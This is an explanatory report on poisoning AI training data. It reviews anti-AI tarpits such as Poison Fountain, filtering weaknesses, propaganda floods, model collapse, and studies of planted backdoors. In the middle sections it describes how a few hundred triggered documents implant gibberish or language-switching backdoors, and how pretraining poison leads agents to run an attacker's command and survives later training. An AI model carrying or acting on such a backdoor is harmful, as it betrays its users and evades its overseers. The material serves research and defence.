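A filter has to process billions of pages with little computation per page, so it usually checks features that a program can count or score without knowledge of the subject, such as length and repetition. Poison Fountain's code does well on these checks. Its syntax is valid 99.7 per cent of the time, and it refers to unavailable software libraries less often than the real code in one curated collection. None of these checks can show that a program does the opposite of what it should.

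Models trained to score quality did no better on this point. DCLM-baseline's scoring model, used on its own, rated 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FineWeb's scoring model gave a similar result because it rewards educational material and most of Poison Fountain's text reads like technical documentation. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) acknowledges that the pipeline it describes doesn't check facts and may keep misinformation.

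Replacing fixed rules with a language model could help filter out nonsense. The instructions that Yu and colleagues published tell the model to delete incoherent text, which should catch most mazes. But they forbid it to correct the text it keeps, even where a bad translation has "fabric" in place of "material", and they don't tell it to check whether statements are true.

Filters based on form also discard a lot of good text. Yu and colleagues used a separate language model to classify pages that common hand-written rules had rejected. Depending on the rule, it classified 31 to 65 per cent of them as worth keeping. Stricter rules would probably discard more of these pages and still let fluent errors through.

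Small technical choices also strongly affect which pages survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of all the pages that survived, 61 per cent did so with only one of the three programs. The estimate of 0.13 per cent for comments comes from one extraction program and one set of filters, so it could be quite different for another developer. Li and colleagues recommend combining the programs' results, which gave them up to 71 per cent more text but would presumably let in more noise as well.

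The biggest uncertainty is about commercial models. Leading AI companies don't publish their full pipelines, and their crawlers may collect different pages from Common Crawl's. The companies may also check sources or facts in ways that the public pipelines don't. Both studies show what openly documented methods let through, but not how much of this material is in a particular company's model.

### Remedies and their costs

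When a filter can't tell whether a page is true, a developer can still check where it came from. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a model covering 34 European languages. They blocked lists of known propaganda sites, including the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood AI training data than to reach human readers. The researchers still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they removed whole groups of documents about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

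Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that this strict filtering may have deprived the model of some social and cultural nuance, such as that found in forum discussions. They could not afford to train a second model without the filter, so nobody knows how much the filtering helped.

Developers could add tarpits and poisoning feeds to such blocklists. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for public announcements, since people had disclosed all three of the captured sites on Reddit. This would miss operators who don't announce their sites. A blocklist also wouldn't exclude a false comment on a respectable site unless the developer blocked the whole site.

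Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs separate comments from the main text, then either drop them or filter them more strictly. A comment would then no longer benefit from the article above it. But comments contain corrections, first-hand experience and answers to technical questions, and on a forum they are the main text. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to any page where people can post without an account, which would penalise good articles for having an open comment section. Site owners could reduce the risk by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post, but this would put off some genuine commenters, and much of the benefit would go to AI developers.

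Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. But ordinary pages also change all the time, and Carlini and colleagues note that a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare them with. The comparison would also miss any comment that was already there at the first crawl.

Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and a false edit made just before a snapshot can end up in it even if an editor removes the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding each snapshot back for a day, and applying the corrections made in that time, would catch about 90 per cent of the bad edits that editors eventually reverse. A five-minute delay would catch 50 per cent. Most websites don't have volunteers who review every edit, so the same delay would achieve much less on them.

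Carlini and colleagues also consider trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. Someone would then have to plant a false claim on many sites, but a developer who applied the rule strictly would lose original reporting and specialist knowledge published on only one site.

Only correctness checks deal directly with fluent errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that the functions a program uses exist, that the program behaves as it should, and that factual claims are true. The first check is easy, but it would catch little of Poison Fountain's code, where the common defects are misused real functions and broken logic. Finding those defects requires running the program against tests that somebody has to write. Checking facts across billions of pages would need a language model, and the models Zhang and colleagues tried judged these defects unreliably.

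Ordinary mistakes make deliberate poison harder to pick out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a language model found factual errors in 1.8 per cent of 10,000 real training documents. Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 pages, one is deliberate poison and 180 contain honest mistakes. A perfect fact-checker would flag 181 pages, and a developer might be happy to lose them all. But if the checker also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the sound pages, the developer would lose about 490 of those as well, nearly three good pages for every bad one.

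## What random noise and targeted poison do to a model

Some false pages get past the filters and into training data, where their effect depends largely on whether they repeat the same claim or pattern. Undirected noise, such as a tarpit's jumbled sentences or a collection of unrelated mistakes, gives a model nothing consistent to learn. Targeted poison repeats one claim or pattern, for example that one car maker is better than another, or that nonsense always follows a certain odd word. A tiny amount of it can change a model that a large amount of noise hardly affects.

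### How a model learns from conflicting pages

During training, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log q, where q is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when q is near 1 and grows as q approaches 0. To reduce the loss, the program raises the score of the token that appeared, in proportion to 1 − q, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability.

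Suppose 100 pages complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and n of them give a particular answer, to which the model assigns probability q. Training on each of those n pages raises the answer's score in proportion to 1 − q, and training on each of the other pages lowers it in proportion to q. These changes cancel when n(1 − q) = (100 − n)q, so q = n/100. A model that fits these pages perfectly therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the pages.

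| The 100 pages | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right, 40 wrong in 40 different ways | 60% | 1% |
| 60 right, 40 with the same wrong answer | 60% | 40% |
| 20 right, 80 wrong in 80 different ways | 20% | 1% |
| 20 right, 80 with the same wrong answer | 20% | 80% |

Random errors only partly average out. In the third row, most of the pages are wrong, yet the right answer is still twenty times as likely as any other. A model that always chose its most likely answer would answer Canberra, but one that chose at random according to its probabilities would be wrong four times in five. Varied errors make a model less reliable without leading it to any particular falsehood, whereas 80 identical errors would teach it one.

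A backdoor avoids competing with clean pages. If an odd string of characters appears only in the poisoned pages, those pages are the model's only evidence of what follows it. Adding a billion clean pages doesn't change this, because none of them contains the string.

This arithmetic leaves out a lot. A model doesn't keep a separate tally for each sentence, and what it learns from one affects its predictions for similar ones. It may also need to see a rare association many times before learning it at all, and only experiments can show how many.

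### Random tokens

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested meaningless noise. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 8 billion tokens of web text. They added random tokens to the data for some copies, so that these made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the total. They then measured each copy's loss on clean text.

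The loss rose by only 0.2 per cent with 5 per cent noise, and by about 1 per cent with 20 per cent noise. The gap was even smaller when the researchers compared models trained for equally long on clean text, so some of the harm came from the noise taking up training time.

Their explanation is that learning the noise costs the model more than it gains. Let p_c be the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose the model can raise p_n by ε/k only by lowering p_c by ε. If noise makes up a share α of the data, a small change of this kind reduces the total loss only when

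α / (k p_n) > (1 − α) / p_c.

Random tokens have no pattern, so k is very large. For example, if p_c is 0.05, p_n is 0.00002 (about the chance of picking a given token at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,000) and k is 10,000, noise would have to exceed 80 per cent of the data before training would favour learning it at the expense of clean text.

The proof assumes that noise and clean text never begin in the same way, so the preceding tokens always identify which kind of text the model is processing. This assumption holds for random tokens and probably almost holds for Iocaine's strings of words. It holds less well for Nepenthes, whose text makes sense for a few words at a time, and it fails for Poison Fountain, whose pages begin like ordinary documentation.

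A model could become less useful even if its loss rises only slightly. Ru and colleagues checked this by using the models' internal representations to classify texts in four standard tests. Average accuracy was 71.2 per cent for the clean model and 71.3 per cent for the one with 20 per cent noise. Noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary is easier to learn, and a model trained with such noise had a lower loss on clean text than the model with evenly spread noise. Its accuracy fell to 69.8 per cent with the simpler of two classifiers, but it did as well as the clean model with the other, so this is weak evidence of harm. Classification accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model can write correct sentences or code.

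### Wrong answers

Plausible mistakes are harder for a model to ignore than gibberish. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied such mistakes by training small models on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its errors. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half the probability.

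With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59 per cent of the time. With the false rule, it gave them 48.8 per cent of the time, and models of other sizes did not favour the truth either. The three smaller models also did not favour correct solutions over random errors. The results support the distinction between varied and consistent errors, but the advantage of truth over random error was modest.

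The advantage looks much bigger on the usual test, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. The same 86-million-parameter model passed that test 87.4 per cent of the time. Krestnikov points out that a model can pass it without preferring the truth, because the wrong solutions split their half of the probability, as the forty wrong capitals do in the table. Krestnikov originally argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress than a set of random errors, but withdrew this explanation after finding that two experiments designed to show it had mostly measured the splitting.

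The effect of errors depends on more than their consistency. In one experiment, a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem still left correct solutions with a 55.6 per cent share, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the results depended on whether the model could learn which wrong answer to expect for each problem. When it could, the correct share fell from about 5 points above half to 7 points below. Varied errors can thus do more harm if there is a pattern in when each one appears.

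Mistakes can also add up over a long chain of reasoning. If a model makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, but 200 steps only 13 per cent of the time. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes this effect in a simplified setting with both short and long solutions. Noise in only the final token makes little difference to later training, but noise in every token "snowballs" and mostly affects the long solutions. A test of one word at a time could miss this damage.

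### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers generally described poison as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1 per cent, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. If the percentage determined the effect, larger models would be safer because an attacker would have to place more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

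The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random places and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

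Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers gave each model 300 unfinished texts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, by which point the text had noticeably broken down.

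The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

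The GPT-2 experiment and the 250 documents both used random tokens, but with very different results. Ru and colleagues added about 420 million random tokens at the 5 per cent level, a thousand times as many as in the 250 documents, and their model hardly changed. Souly and colleagues always put theirs after the same trigger, so the model learned from every document that gibberish follows the trigger, regardless of the particular string.

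Clean pages don't compete with the poison because they don't contain the trigger, but that doesn't explain why a bigger training set doesn't weaken the poison in some other way. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could make up for the extra clean text. They also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective. A model may therefore need a certain number of separate training updates to learn the poisoned behaviour, however many poisoned examples each update includes.

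A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, the researchers started from a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Documents used early in training may therefore matter less than those used near the end.

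### What the result leaves open

Neither gibberish nor German is especially dangerous, but Souly and colleagues also trained a model to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. However, this poison was in the fine-tuning data, which developers usually choose or commission themselves, so a false page on the open web would rarely get there.

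The researchers say they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. They also say that more complicated behaviours, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, might take more poison. They argue more confidently that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training sets give attackers more places to put a fixed number of documents. That is a reasonable inference from the trend, but they tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. The headline of Nolan (2025), *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, claims more than the experiments showed.

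A promotional website for Poison Fountain misreads the study in a different way, citing it as proof that a few hundred documents can "significantly impact LLM performance". The poisoned models wrote normally unless the trigger appeared in the prompt, so a user who never typed it would notice nothing. The study is good evidence that a few hundred coordinated documents can plant a hidden behaviour, but not that a few hundred assorted bad documents make a model worse.

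Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a small part of which taught the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. This training included examples of good behaviour, training on people's preferences, and practice on tasks that a program could mark.

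The backdoor survived all of these stages. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and the trigger was something that could turn up in ordinary work, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9 per cent and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string planted in the material the agent read, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

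At 0.1 per cent, the poison in this attack came to around 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison had a slightly lower success rate. Still, the result suggests that Souly and colleagues were right to warn that 250 documents might not be enough for a harmful action. A success rate of 1 per cent would still matter to an attacker who could reach thousands of agents.

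### Shifting an opinion

A backdoor works only when somebody supplies its trigger, but a propagandist or advertiser would want a model to favour their side whenever the subject came up. Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoning could achieve this with text that could fit in a comment section. They chose three pairs of rivals: the car makers Citroen and Renault, the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus, and the Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that all favoured the same side for different reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

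They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens. To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the promoted side with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the promoted side about half the time.

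The researchers tested each model twice, first as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and again after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies so that it acts as an assistant. The tuning data contained no poison. The table shows the rise in preference for the promoted side, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

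| Parameters | Poison rate | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, cutting the poison to a hundredth of its original amount still left more than half of the effect. The first few thousand repetitions seem to produce most of the effect, and later ones add little.

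Even the lowest rate, 0.001 per cent, takes a lot of poison. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so about 520,000 of them were poisoned. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the finished training set, or forty times the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor. With the inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent that Graf and colleagues estimated, a campaign would have to target about 8 million pages to get that many comments into the set.

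The figures for small and large models at the same poisoning rate are also hard to compare. The effect at 0.001 per cent grew from 3.0 points in the smallest base model to 11.2 in the largest, but the largest was also trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens. This result neither contradicts nor confirms the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents works at every model size, because Graf and colleagues held the rate constant rather than the number of documents.

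After instruction tuning, little of the effect remained in the larger models. A rise of two or three points may not be real, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, and in the model with 709 million parameters, the highest poison rate produced a smaller rise than either of the lower ones. Graf and colleagues also removed the labels that marked the poison as questions and answers, which would make it harder for a filter to spot. Unlabelled poison worked almost as well in base models, but in the largest tuned model it lowered the preference by 0.3 points, a negligible change.

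Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better through later training, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of their bias. The most likely reason is that a backdoor depends on a trigger, and clean training that never includes the trigger does little to change how the model responds to it. A general preference for Boeing is easier to remove because tuning changes how the model answers questions of every kind. But this is only a guess, because the two studies differed in many other ways, including the amount of poison, the tuning and the measure of success.

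These results are fairly reassuring for anyone who asks an assistant to compare two famous companies, but less so for subjects with little written about them online. Graf and colleagues chose rivals that people write about constantly, so there was a lot of ordinary text to counteract their poison.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues put medical falsehoods into the training data of language models. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. That is the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues used, but it could be a large part of what a model reads about one obscure treatment. Alber and colleagues poisoned some medical subjects in The Pile, a public training set, and left others alone for comparison.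 Depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common of these subjects, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest, according to the study's supplement.

If true statements about a drug make up 0.002 per cent of a training set and false ones make up 0.001 per cent, a third of its statements about the drug are false. Nightshade exploits the same weakness in image models. The percentage of the whole training set that is false is therefore a poor guide to the danger for a rare drug, or for a private individual with only a few pages about them online.

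The Pravda network could be a real case of consistent poison on a narrow range of subjects. By November 2025, Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 of its English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) predicts that they will "almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data. The experiments make this plausible for base models, at least where the network repeats a claim that few other sites discuss. But developers' filters will exclude many of the pages, and instruction tuning may remove much of the bias from the rest, so nobody can tell from the number of archived pages how much the answers will change.

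### What a flood of varied errors might do

Poison Fountain falls between random tokens and coordinated poison. Its text is fluent, so a model can't easily ignore it as noise, but its errors don't promote a particular belief. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service, of which 98 per cent were unique. They found broken logic in 56.7 per cent of the code samples they checked and misused functions in 57.9 per cent, and many had both. Of the prose samples, 41.8 per cent contained a made-up fact.

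Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so its effect can only be inferred. Landymore reports the project's claim that code with logic errors can damage models trained on it, but adds that AI companies may be able to filter it out. Zhang and colleagues showed that the filters in public pipelines mostly don't remove it, which makes it more important to know how the code affects models trained on it.

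The made-up facts are probably the least harmful part. A model whose training data mentions the Fort Worth Astros once will also have seen many thousands of mentions of the Houston Astros. A false name would have to recur to have much effect, and the service seldom repeats one. The danger is greater for obscure facts, where a false page may be the only page on the subject, but a model is also less likely to memorize something that appears only once.

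Broken code could do more harm, because the same kinds of mistake may recur in thousands of different programs. If the generator often reverses the two branches of a condition, for example, a model could learn to do the same even though no two programs are alike. Krestnikov's false rules worked this way, applying the same mistake to many problems. Zhang and colleagues sorted the defects into broad types but did not measure how often the same mistake recurred within a type, so it is unclear how consistent the mistakes are.

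Good code in the training set would still dilute bad code of this kind. Suppose that 5 per cent of the ordinary programs in a training set are defective. If Poison Fountain supplied 1 per cent of all the programs, and two-thirds of those were defective, the overall share of defective programs would rise from 5 to about 5.6 per cent. In a set of 100 million programs, Poison Fountain would have to supply a million to reach 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found ten in the archived crawls they searched.

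If Poison Fountain's pages have a recognisable style, a model might also learn that programs in that style tend to be broken, and still write sound ones elsewhere. This is harder when the pages closely resemble real documentation, so the fluency that gets the poison past filters may also make it more harmful to the model.

Later training is another obstacle to noise flooding. Developers often train coding models by running the programs they write and rewarding those that pass a set of tests. These tests would expose a general tendency to write broken logic, and training would reduce it. A backdoor would go undetected because the tests don't contain its trigger. A flood of varied errors is therefore nearly the opposite of the attacks that have worked with little poison. It needs a large share of the data, anyone who tests the model can see its effects, and ordinary training reduces them.

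Poison Fountain's developer could change this by switching the service from varied errors to a single repeated lesson. The number of documents would then matter more than their share of the data. But the harm would be a hidden trigger or a bias about one subject, which wouldn't achieve the project's stated aim of making models worse in general.

Researchers could test the present version with a moderate amount of computing. Graf and colleagues needed roughly nine hours on four nodes of high-end graphics processors to train each of their largest models. A team with similar equipment could train one model on ordinary code, a second with 1 per cent of that code replaced by Poison Fountain's, and a third with the same 1 per cent removed. It could then count how many of each model's programs passed a standard set of tests. If the second model did no worse than the third, the errors would have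 done no harm beyond the loss of the good code they replaced.

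## Synthetic text at web scale and model collapse

Zhang and colleagues found only a few hundred documents from anti-AI tools in the crawls they searched. Text that models produce for other purposes is far more common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single crawl now holds hundreds of millions of pages containing such text. Most people who publish it want to earn money or avoid writing it themselves, and don't care how it affects models.

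*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found a clear financial incentive, such as adverts or a paid service, on 79.6 per cent of the mostly machine-written websites it examined, compared with 59.9 per cent of other sites. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to plumbers, heating contractors and clinics that wanted text to accompany an appointment form. One group of 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, held more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every post to a single fictitious author.

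Unlike a deliberate flood, this text isn't filled with errors on purpose. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, had people check factual claims from web pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of false claims. The test could easily have missed a small rise, since the checkers covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight per month. Still, the results don't suggest an error rate anywhere near that of Poison Fountain, where two-fifths of the prose samples contained a made-up fact.

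Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more alike than human-written ones, with pairs of AI pages scoring 33 per cent higher on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The AI pages were also much more likely to be cheerful. Synthetic text therefore resembles targeted poison in one respect, although nobody is targeting the models that train on it. It comes from a small number of models that write in similar ways, so a new model trained on it sees the same patterns repeatedly and learns to write as the older models do.

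### How much of the web is synthetic

Estimates differ mainly because some studies count new pages and others count everything still online. Dolezal and colleagues sampled English pages from the time the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counted only articles with a publication date. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Visokay and colleagues took 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. He and Govindan classified whole English-language sites, using 15 pages from each.

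| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35%, wholly or partly AI-written |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50%, mainly AI-written |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 crawl | 35%, with clear signs of AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 crawl | 10%, with clear signs of AI |
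| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 crawl | 24%, wholly or partly AI-written |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 21%, mostly AI-written |

The best-supported estimates are that about a third of new English pages and about half of articles are synthetic. Both shares are well below the 90 per cent of online content that Europol, the EU's police agency, predicted for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

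The detectors behind the figures for new pages did well in tests. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and each wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent. On 6,000 articles generated by three recent models, each missed 2 per cent or fewer on average, but Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked. Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram, one of the three detectors, after it made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they tested only 40 texts at each length. The Pew Research Center's figure for recent pages rests on at most 1,500 pages because, according to its methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date.

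The share of all pages is much less certain. Visokay and colleagues put it at 33 per cent for pages only in English, more than three times the Pew figure for almost the same month, although both teams used Common Crawl and the free version of Pangram. Part of the gap comes from correcting for the detector's mistakes. If the detector catches a share t of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share is

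(flagged share − f) / (t − f).

The Pew team flagged 10 per cent of pages, and about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-written English text. Putting those numbers into the formula gives about 13 per cent, so missed pages explain little of the gap between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues also used a different detector setting from Pew's, which flagged 4.5 per cent of older English-only pages. They gave the detector only the main text of each page and excluded pages where that text was shorter than 500 characters. Their range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent for the whole web doesn't account for the effect such choices might have.

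Detectors can also miss text from newer models. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with the commercial website builder Wix. Their method, which relies on the free detector Binoculars, recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, although a paid version of Pangram correctly classified all the Wix posts they gave it. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars as their second detector and measured their detectors' miss rates on text from models no newer than 2025. Both studies may therefore undercount the latest AI text.

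AI text's share of all pages also seems to be growing faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that its share of new articles had stayed near 50 per cent for five quarters. A constant share of new articles would still raise the share of all pages as old ones disappear, but it wouldn't explain the acceleration. Other kinds of page, or people using AI to rewrite old pages, may explain it.

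Synthetic text is spread unevenly across the web. In August 2026, it appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages on the sites with the fewest important links to them, compared with 11.6 per cent on the best-connected sites (such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times) and about 6 per cent on US government sites. A developer who favours well-known sources would therefore collect less synthetic text than the overall share suggests.

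### A bell curve that shrinks

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained over successive generations on model output. A simple example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures spread. An experimenter draws 100 numbers from it and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted mean is the sample's average, x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. The experimenter then discards the old numbers, draws 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, fits again and repeats the process.

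On average, the fitted variance is slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. For any sample of n numbers,

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The average of n numbers has variance σ²/n, so the expected value of n(x̄ − μ)² is σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ² for Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and dividing by n gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². With 100 numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

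Losing variance affects rare values most. In the original distribution, about one number in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and one in 741 is more than three above it. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, only one number in 20 exceeds the first threshold, which makes such numbers about three times rarer. Only one in 2.8 million exceeds the second, which makes those nearly 4,000 times rarer.

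Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, but this doesn't prevent collapse. Each round still multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves it 1 per cent lower. The variance shrinks in most runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 36 per cent of its original variance with the correction and 13 per cent without it. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation without the correction. It doesn't tend to return to its original value, because no later round uses the original numbers.

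Larger samples greatly slow the process. With a million numbers in each round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01 per cent. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so chance alone would have little effect on common patterns, though it could still remove a rare fact that appears only a few times. Larger samples don't help with systematic errors. For example, people often set a model to favour its likelier outputs, which removes some of the rare ones in every round.

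### Keeping the old data

Old pages stay on the web when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each generation of models trains on all the data produced so far. They used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. The first model learns its weights from T real data points, whose values include random noise of variance σ². It then produces T new values for the same features, with fresh noise. The next model trains on these and all the earlier data, and each later generation repeats the process.

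The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true relationship. If each new batch replaces the last, the error of the nth model is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If the batches accumulate, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645). When the ith batch arrives, it makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the weights 1/i as far as it would if the batch were the whole training set. The error is proportional to the square of that distance, so the ith batch adds 1/i² of the first model's error, which is 1 in the table.

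| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | Synthetic data only, but more each time | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, 99 per cent of the accumulated data is synthetic, but the error is less than two-thirds higher than in the first generation because the original real batch is still in the training data. The 99 synthetic batches do not improve the model, since the first model, trained on the real batch alone, has a lower error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that later work extended the result to a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution.

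### The dispute over collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the first widely known demonstration of model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding as "irreversible defects", in which rare events vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that Shumailov's team, in experiments first described in 2023, had kept the amount of data fixed and generated each new training set entirely from the previous model.

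Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing and accumulating data by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the last, the loss on held-out stories rose, and by the tenth generation one model was writing sentences like "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

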